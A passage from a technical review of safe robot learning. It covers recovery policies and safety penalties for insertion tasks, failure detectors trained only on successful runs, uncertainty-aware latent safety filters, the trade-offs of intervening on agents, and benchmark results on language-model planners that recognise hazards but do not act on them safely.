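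In the physical experiment, a Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. It began with 50 successful demonstrations and then practised for three hours. The recovery policy had learned from 200 human demonstrations of backing out of near-failures, and its reward was the negative of the critic's risk estimate. The table gives averages over three sessions, with success measured in 50 attempts after each session.

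| Method | Final success | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, no safety signal | 61% | 49 |
| The same with a penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Learning system built for physical robots, no safety signal | 71% | 56 |
| That system with recovery triggered by an ordinary critic's risk estimate | 68% | 35 |
| That system with recovery triggered by the new critic's risk estimate | 66% | 32 |
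| That system with recovery triggered by risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

Recovery based on risk alone prevented accidents but did not help the robot learn the task. Adding the uncertainty trigger roughly halved the remaining accidents and raised success by 17 percentage points, which is large compared with the variation of about 4 points between sessions. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the connector often jams in unfamiliar positions, and backing out returns the robot to positions where its demonstrations are useful.

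The researchers chose the forbidden areas and the force limit, and marked by hand when each recorded run first failed. They used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the two thresholds. They do not say how many failure demonstrations they used in total to train the critic.

The critic detected 82 percent of unsafe runs in ordinary conditions, but only 57 percent after the researchers added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. It still recognised 91 percent of safe runs. The definition of failure had not changed, so the failures it missed were of a kind it had trained on. A set of five separate critics, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty, did worse and detected 43 percent.

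### When a safety signal helps with the task

A robot that hits the rim of a hole while inserting a peg has acted unsafely and usually failed the task too, so information about collisions should help it both stay safe and complete the task. Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) tested this in simulation in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*. A robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. Its policy controlled both the movement and how strongly the arm responded to contact. Before weighting, the policy earned 200 points for completing the task and lost 10 for a safety violation. Any collision ended the attempt, with or without the penalty.

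The researchers trained eight versions of the policy, which differed in how many controller settings they could adjust, and then trained them all again without the penalty. Average collisions per training session rose from 267 to 386. In one version they rose from 183 to 392, but in another only from 451 to 457. Learning also slowed, with one version taking about 20,000 steps to reach a score of 100, compared with 12,000 with the penalty. Removing a penalty can only raise the score for the same behaviour, so the change in scoring cannot explain the delay.

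This is a compound skill in the sense used for the stirring robot, and the safety signal sped it up. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the physical robot, where they always used the penalty. They also used a separate layer that blocked unreachable positions and excessive joint speeds and ended the attempt if the contact force was too high. The robot learned to fit a ring onto a bolt with 0.2 millimetres of clearance, averaging 34 or 45 collisions per session depending on the version.

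The USB experiment comes closest to a hardware version of the comparison. Adding a penalty to the standard learner raised its success rate from 61 to 70 percent and reduced unsafe events from 49 to 37 per session. The experiment included only three sessions per method, but its results agree with the simulation.

Li and colleagues offer a formula for the benefit of replacing risky actions. According to their theorem, the extra improvement is at least

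p · δ · (1 − ε)

minus a term proportional to ε. Here p is how often the task policy proposes a risky action, δ is how much better safe actions are for the task than risky ones, and ε is how often the recovery policy itself chooses an unsafe action. For an insertion robot, δ is probably large, because collisions end the attempt. For a stirring robot it may be negative, because vigorous strokes can earn more reward even when they spill.

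The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that safe actions are better for the task on average, then treats the recovery policy's actions as at least that good. A recovery policy that always retreats from the wall could be safe and still contribute nothing to the push. The theorem therefore identifies a useful condition but does not guarantee faster learning, which fits the mixed results on the physical robot.

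If safe actions are no better for the task, a safety signal mostly restricts exploration. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma, in which methods that enforce safety tightly often cripple task performance and methods that put reward first frequently violate safety constraints. How the task policy learns from an intervention also matters. A penalty directly changes which actions the policy learns to favour, but with a filter the policy can keep proposing the same bad action indefinitely. *Recovery RL* deals with this by relabelling, as described above. In the USB experiment, the robot instead stored the movements it actually made, and the published learning curve shows that interventions became less frequent as the policy improved.

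An intervention can also improve a finished policy's performance without retraining it. Liu and colleagues trained a wrench policy and a failure forecaster in simulation, then used both on a physical arm without further training. The forecaster learned from 10,000 simulated attempts, labelled only as successes or failures. When it predicts failure from the recent positions of the wrench and nut, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again.

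The policy already described positions relative to the nut, which had raised success on the physical arm to more than 90 percent. Retrying reduced the remaining failures from 11 to 2 in 150 attempts across three sizes, and successful attempts took only 2 to 7 more steps on average. A simpler rule that retried based only on elapsed time failed 5 times and took longer. These small improvements matter because tightening a nut requires many insertions in a row. Raising the success rate of each insertion from 92 to 96 percent raises the chance of completing 20 without a failure from 19 to 44 percent.

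Liu and colleagues identified three causes of failure: the wrench sticks to the nut, the nut turns when touched, or the wrench starts in an unfamiliar position. The forecaster predicts only whether the attempt will succeed, so it needs no separate signal for each cause, and lifting the wrench deals with all three. The forecaster could also catch an unlisted cause that changes the movement in a recognisable way. This approach works because a failed insertion, unlike spilled soup, does no harm and lets the robot start again.

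### Learning speed with the human work included

The evidence suggests that a safety signal helps robots learn a task in fewer steps when failures also interfere with the task. The insertion penalty is the clearest example, though that result comes only from simulation. In one published USB session on hardware, the uncertainty trigger reached 84 percent success after 175 minutes, compared with 69 percent for recovery based on an ordinary critic. The surgical robot's reward also rose faster with the two-policy design, but its learning curves omit episodes with collisions, and some use only one of three runs. The three tasks in *Failure-Aware RL* show no consistent gain.

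The number of failures during practice fell in every physical comparison, but this number excludes the failures that people caused beforehand. In the USB experiment, the best method had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than the same learning system without a safety signal. Setting its thresholds alone took 50 failed runs, and the critic needed further failure demonstrations. Staged failures are usually less harmful than those of an exploring robot, because a person can move slowly and stop before anything breaks. Still, nobody would want to stage 50 failures such as burns or cracked screens. Some detectors avoid this problem by learning from successful runs alone, but their alarms contain no information about how to recover.

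The total amount of training, including safety training, looks less favourable when people's time is counted. The USB system used 200 recovery demonstrations and 100 runs to set the thresholds. These 300 recordings would take an hour if each lasted 12 seconds, the maximum length of an attempt, not counting resets, labelling or the failure demonstrations. If the recordings are used for only one practice session, they save human time only if the 41 avoided events would have taken more than about a minute and a half each, on average, to deal with. Pulling out a jammed connector probably takes less time than that, but replacing a motherboard takes much more. If the same recordings are used for three sessions, as they were in the experiment, the break-even time falls to about half a minute per event.

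None of these experiments measured how much work it takes to add one new failure mode after training. The recording times in *Failure-Aware RL* suggest that recording new failure and recovery demonstrations would take 20 to 40 minutes, if a new failure needs about as many demonstrations as the original task did. The designer would then retrain the shared world model and recovery policy. The designer could use saved recordings of the old failures along with the new ones, so the robot would not have to repeat the old failures. The designer would still have to check whether retraining had made the model or policy worse at what it had learned earlier.

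## Tests on failures and hazards missing from training

In the physical experiments, people defined the failures beforehand and often staged them. A robot in a home will also meet failures that nobody defined, and it can avoid them only if the system detects that a run is going wrong. Researchers have tried to detect this by measuring how unfamiliar a scene is or how uncertain a learned world model is, and by using the general knowledge in models trained on text and images.

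Most of the robots in these tests learned by imitating demonstrations. The main exception is a simulated arm trained by reinforcement learning to pull a block from a stack. A detector that uses only camera images and planned movements could monitor either kind of robot, but it needs successful runs from a policy that has stopped changing. A robot starting reinforcement learning has no such runs, and each improvement makes its older runs less representative. It also deliberately randomises its movements, so erratic movement is a poor warning sign during training. These detectors are therefore better suited to a robot that has finished training than to one that is still exploring.

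Monitoring may still help a robot that learns by trial and error. *ActProbe* (2026) estimates the probability of failure at each step from the movements a policy plans. During reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, it reduced the interactions with the environment needed to reach task competence by a factor of 2.9, though the policy had already had some training.

### Learning only from success

A robot that puts a square nut on a peg can drop the nut early, drop it late, fail to pick it up, or leave it tilted in several ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports all of these from a single policy and concludes that nobody could collect examples of every failure. The paper's detector trains only on successful runs and calculates how unusual the current situation is.

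One of the scores they tested uses two neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce g's output on data from successful runs. The novelty score is the remaining difference:

score(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖²

Here o is what the robot observes and, in some versions, the movements it plans. The outputs of g have no meaning, but f can match them only on the kinds of input it was trained on. For a level bowl, g might give 0.80 and f 0.79, so the score is 0.0001. For a tipping bowl, g might give 0.30 while f still gives 0.90, so the score is 0.36.

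The designer then needs an alarm threshold, which *conformal prediction* sets from a sample of successful runs. Suppose a stirring robot completes 19 successful runs. The designer notes the highest score in each run and uses the second highest of these 19 peaks as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 10 percent.

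Suppose the robot makes 100 more runs, of which 90 succeed and 10 fail. If seven of the failures push the score above the threshold, the detector raises seven correct alarms and about nine false ones, and it misses three failures. The designer chose the rate of false alarms in advance, but the method does not control the number of misses, because no failures went into the calculation. The limit on false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same. If somebody opens a blind and the extra light raises every score, many successful runs will set off the alarm.

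Scores also change during a normal run, so Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary with time. They applied this to an earlier detector from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which used a fixed threshold. A robot that plans several steps ahead makes a new plan before it has finished the old one, and this detector measures how much the two disagree where they overlap. On the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but with the fixed threshold the alarm came at step 352. With a time-varying threshold it came at step 119, and a weighted measure of accuracy rose from 38 to 76 percent. But when the robot had to move a can, which took 116 steps, the alarm still did not come until step 306, and accuracy fell from 31 to 22 percent.

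Xu and colleagues report their results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged as failures. Guessing would give 50 percent. With the best detection score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. A designer, who has to choose one detection score before seeing the results, should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

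### Two warning signs instead of one

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a measure of novelty with a measure of how scattered the robot's plans are. At each step, the detector draws many possible plans from the policy. If half go left around an obstacle and half go right, the plans differ widely but form two tight groups, which is normal for a policy that has seen people do both. If the plans point in all directions, the policy's training probably gives it little guidance. The detector adds up each measure over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high.

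The tests covered three benchmark tasks and two physical tasks (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The table gives averages over all five, with alarm times expressed as a share of the maximum run length allowed.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Simple time-varying | 91% | 35% | 30% |
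| Both signs | Time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either sign | Simple time-varying | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The detector caught nine in ten failures without having trained on any, but it also flagged a third of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for the band and the constant threshold, but not for the simple time-varying threshold that gave this result. Even with the band and the constant threshold, the detector flagged 13 to 16 percent of successful runs, though the calibration aimed for between 1 and 10 percent. One likely reason is that the tests included unfamiliar scenes, which the proof excludes. Another is that the physical tasks had only ten calibration runs each, and n runs cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1), which is about 9 percent for ten.

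The alarm times are also hard to interpret because they show how much of the run had passed, not how much time was left before the failure. An alarm 30 percent of the way through a run is too late to prevent the soup from spilling at 20 percent.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Xu and colleagues tested the detectors by changing the conditions on their physical robot. They crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it, and in the cleaning task they replaced the white or grey towel with a green one. The robot had never seen the spatula or a green towel. It still folded the crumpled towel in 58 percent of 50 runs. One version of the policy cleaned up the spill with the green towel in 76 percent of runs, so an alarm at every green towel would have been wrong about three times out of four.

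With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most of the detectors raised far too many alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable, because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it succeeded. They also recalculated the thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions, using 17 runs for the crumpled towel. This is practical for a factory that changes its parts twice a year. In a home, somebody would have to notice each change and then let the robot work without a reliable alarm until it had succeeded often enough to reset the thresholds.

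Requiring a second warning sign reduces this problem. Both measures used by Römer and colleagues were lower on average for successes in unfamiliar scenes than for failures in familiar ones. But the values for individual runs overlap, which is why so many false alarms remain.

A failure can also look familiar. The policy in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that carried an empty gripper to the plate moved much as it did in a successful run. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. Such a score could easily miss a gripper that had closed on nothing.

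Training on successes also depends on what people count as a success. In the stirring experiment, the base skill left the bowl 11 centimetres out of place on average. If a designer had labelled those runs as successful because the balls moved far enough, a novelty detector would have learned to treat sliding as normal, and would not have flagged a failure that Ak and colleagues considered worth a separate prevention skill. The designer still has to recognise failures well enough to keep them out of the training data, even without having to list them.

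### Treating ignorance as danger

A detector only raises an alarm, but a *safety filter* also replaces any robot action that would lead to trouble. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that works inside a learned world model, which compresses camera images into a short list of numbers called a latent state.

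The model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action will end safely. In one demonstration, a simulated car had to avoid a region that did not appear in the training data. The model predicted that a car driving into the region would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions will approve the action.

Seo and colleagues therefore count high uncertainty as a failure. Each latent state z has a safety margin

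m(z) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is negative for failures the model has learned to recognise, u is the model's uncertainty about the step that led to z, ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose ℓ is 0.6, κ is 1 and ε is 0.5. If u is 0.2, the margin is 0.3 and the state counts as safe. If u is 0.8, the margin is −0.3 and the state counts as a failure, although nothing in it resembles a known danger.

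Like the barrier function, the filter also takes later failures into account. It learns a value

V(z) = (1 − γ) · m(z) + γ · min{ m(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the state that the model predicts after action a. With γ close to 1, this is roughly the worst margin that the robot will meet on the safest path it has. If the margins on that path are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, the value is about −0.2 and the robot is already too late. When the proposed action would bring the value close to zero or below, the filter replaces it with the safest action available.

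For u, the researchers train several networks to predict the next state and calculate

u = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

Suppose five networks predict where a ball will land. If all five give the same wide range, the landing spot is unpredictable. The combined prediction is then exactly as uncertain as the separate ones, so u is zero. If each network predicts a different spot with high confidence, the combined prediction is much more uncertain than the separate ones, which means that the networks lack training data for this situation. SEVI's reliability estimate is based on a similar distinction. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on recordings kept out of training.

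In a test with a simulated car, 1,000 recordings showed it driving only inside a safe strip. The filter correctly classified 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones without having seen a failure. Raising its threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 95 to 43 percent. The test also favours the method because everything beyond the recorded strip was dangerous, while the green towel shows that situations missing from the recordings aren't always dangerous.

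In the more demanding manipulation test, a simulated Franka arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The task policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a mild penalty for failures. The table compares filters over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
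| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and lack of experience | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter trained only on successful runs gives the best indication of what a robot can gain without examples of failure. It prevented about a third of the failures, slightly more than the filter that learned from labelled failures but ignored uncertainty. Using both labelled failures and uncertainty prevented about half, but the robot ran out of time more often, and the filter replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. When the filter also treated ordinary unpredictability as danger, the robot failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

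On a physical arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded runs that had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with the full filter than with one that ignored uncertainty. In both the block and the Jenga tests, the training data included the failure that the researchers counted, a fallen block or tower. The results are therefore good evidence that the filter can block new routes to a known failure, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

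The method assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears while it works. These assumptions make the problem easier than the one Liaw and Plaut studied, where they proved that no learner can handle inputs far from familiar ones. The filter is meant to keep the robot away from unfamiliar states, but it cannot do this if a child puts a new object in the bowl.

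### When an accurate warning makes things worse

Interrupting a robot after a false alarm can ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in language-model agents that answered questions, looked up information or did household tasks in a simulation. A separate model predicted whether the agent would fail, and if the predicted risk was high, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions.

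The monitor was very accurate. Given one failing and one successful run, it assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94 percent of the time. Yet with its interventions, one agent's success at answering questions fell from 64 to 38 percent. Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with a simple formula:

change in success = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Here p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. Intervention raises the success rate only if

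p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82 percent of the time. It failed 89 percent of the time. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 measured in the pilot for undoing actions. If the agent had failed only 20 percent of the time, intervention with the same r and d would have lowered its success rate by 42 percentage points.

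Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even a monitor with perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because the agents performed poorly when corrected midway. The formula applies to any system because it uses only counts of outcomes, but r and d need measuring again on each robot, since a robot arm may handle correction better or worse than a language model.

It leaves out harm, however. A robot that stops at every alarm rescues no runs, so r is zero and its success rate can only fall, but stopping may still be right if it prevents a burn. The detector that caught 91 percent of failures also flagged 35 percent of successes. If 10 percent of runs would fail and every alarm comes in time, stopping prevents 91 failures in 1,000 runs and gives up 315 successes. This is worthwhile if the harm from a failure is more than about 3.5 times the benefit of a completed task, which is easily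 true of spilling hot soup on a person but not of dropping a towel.

### Calling a stronger policy

A robot can also respond to an alarm by handing control to a more capable model. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) paired a small, 450-million-parameter robot model with one about nine times as large. A small network called a probe estimated the risk of failure from the small model's internal activity. When the estimated risk was high, the large model took over for at least 30 steps.

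Chen compared this with handovers timed without the probe, using 700 simulated runs for each method. The small model on its own failed in 646 of its 700 runs.

| Handover | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| When the probe predicts failure | 65 of 646 | 10 of 54 |
| Same amount of help, timed without the probe | 30 of 646 | 17 of 54 |
| At random steps | 33 of 646 | 10 of 54 |

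These comparisons show that the warning itself was useful, since the large model did a similar share of the work in each case. The benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because the simulator did not always give the same result for the same run. When Chen recalculated the comparison with alternative results, the typical advantage over help without the probe fell by about half but never disappeared.

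Overall success rose from 7.7 to 15.6 percent. By Vasudev and colleagues' formula, the same rates of rescue and disruption would lower the success of any robot that fails less than about 65 percent of the time. In a pilot, the small model had failed only about 67 percent of the time, and at that failure rate the gain would have been less than one point. The gain could be larger than this estimate, because easier runs are probably also easier to rescue.

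A method that returned to an earlier point and tried again rescued 15.5 percent of the failures, against 10.1 percent for the handovers. Chen says in one place that the retries used the small model and in another that they used a strong one, so the comparison doesn't show whether handing over to a stronger policy is worthwhile. The probe also learned from labelled failures, though the labels recorded only whether a run failed, not how. It might therefore recognise an unlisted failure if the early signs were similar, but the experiment did not test this separately.

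### Going back to a safe position

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of retreat in more detail. While the robot works, the system saves the robot's joint positions when the predicted risk is low. If the risk rises, the robot moves back to one of these positions and the same policy generates a new plan. The policy's choice of movements is partly random, so the new plan may avoid the problem.

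The system predicts the probability and timing of body hazards, such as collisions and getting stuck, and object hazards, such as dropping something or knocking it over. A small network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation decides whether to continue, save a position or go back. The table gives results for one robot model over 384 simulated runs per method.

| Method | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
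|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New plan from the present position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Going back, with fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Going back, with the learned decision | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

A new plan alone helped much less with body hazards, probably because an arm wedged against a shelf needs to move away before any plan can work. Task success hardly changed, so the interventions must have rescued about as many runs as they spoiled. Their benefit was in avoiding hazards, which a comparison of success rates would not show. On physical robots that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, hazards fell by about 78 percent on average.

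Some of the simulated tasks were new to the robot model, but the predictor had already learned their hazards from examples that the simulator or a person had labelled. Lou and colleagues say that new types of hazard need their own labels. The robot model needs no retraining, so adding a failure mode requires only collecting labelled examples and retraining the predictor. Going back restores only the robot's joint positions, so it can take a spoon out of a tilting bowl but cannot put spilled soup back.

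### Hazards that common knowledge could supply

A novelty detector may not distinguish a knife beside a person's hand from any other kitchen scene. A model trained on text and images could recognise the hazard before the robot has any experience of it, because its training data probably include many descriptions of knife accidents. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this knowledge leads to safe behaviour. In its simulations, a model received a task and chose the robot's actions, mostly from a menu of skills such as grasping, pouring and asking a person for help.

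In the longest task, the robot had to choose a microwave-safe container, put food in it and prepare to heat it. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the goal in 48 of 100 runs, but never safely.

The models often recognised a hazard but still failed to handle it safely. When a person's hand was near the fruit that the robot had to cut, the smaller GPT-4o mini identified the danger in all 100 runs, but it never asked for help and every run ended unsafely. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80. In another task, a power strip lay near a plant that needed watering. In one set of 100 runs, GPT-4o mini recognised the electrical hazard every time, but in 52 of them its first plan was to put the strip somewhere safe without picking it up first, and all 52 failed the safety check.

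Making the watering can task easier, with a simpler way to grip the can, raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 64 to 100 percent but lowered its rate of safe success from 36 percent to zero. Explicit safety instructions also had mixed effects. In four tasks, they made GPT-4o end more runs in a safe state, but its rate of safe success fell from 59 to 21 percent because it left many more tasks unfinished. The smallest of the three models compared improved its rate of safe success from 19 to 47 percent.

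Most of the tests also partly listed the hazards, because the instructions included general rules, such as moving electrical devices before pouring water, and five worked examples. In a comparison on three tasks, adding the rules raised the rate of safe success for four of five models, by at most 13 points. Testing a planner without such rules would better show whether general knowledge can replace a list of failures.

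All five models are from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these rates are out of date. But in their 2026 tests of much newer Claude models, Bhamidipaty and colleagues still found a gap between recognising a hazard and acting safely.
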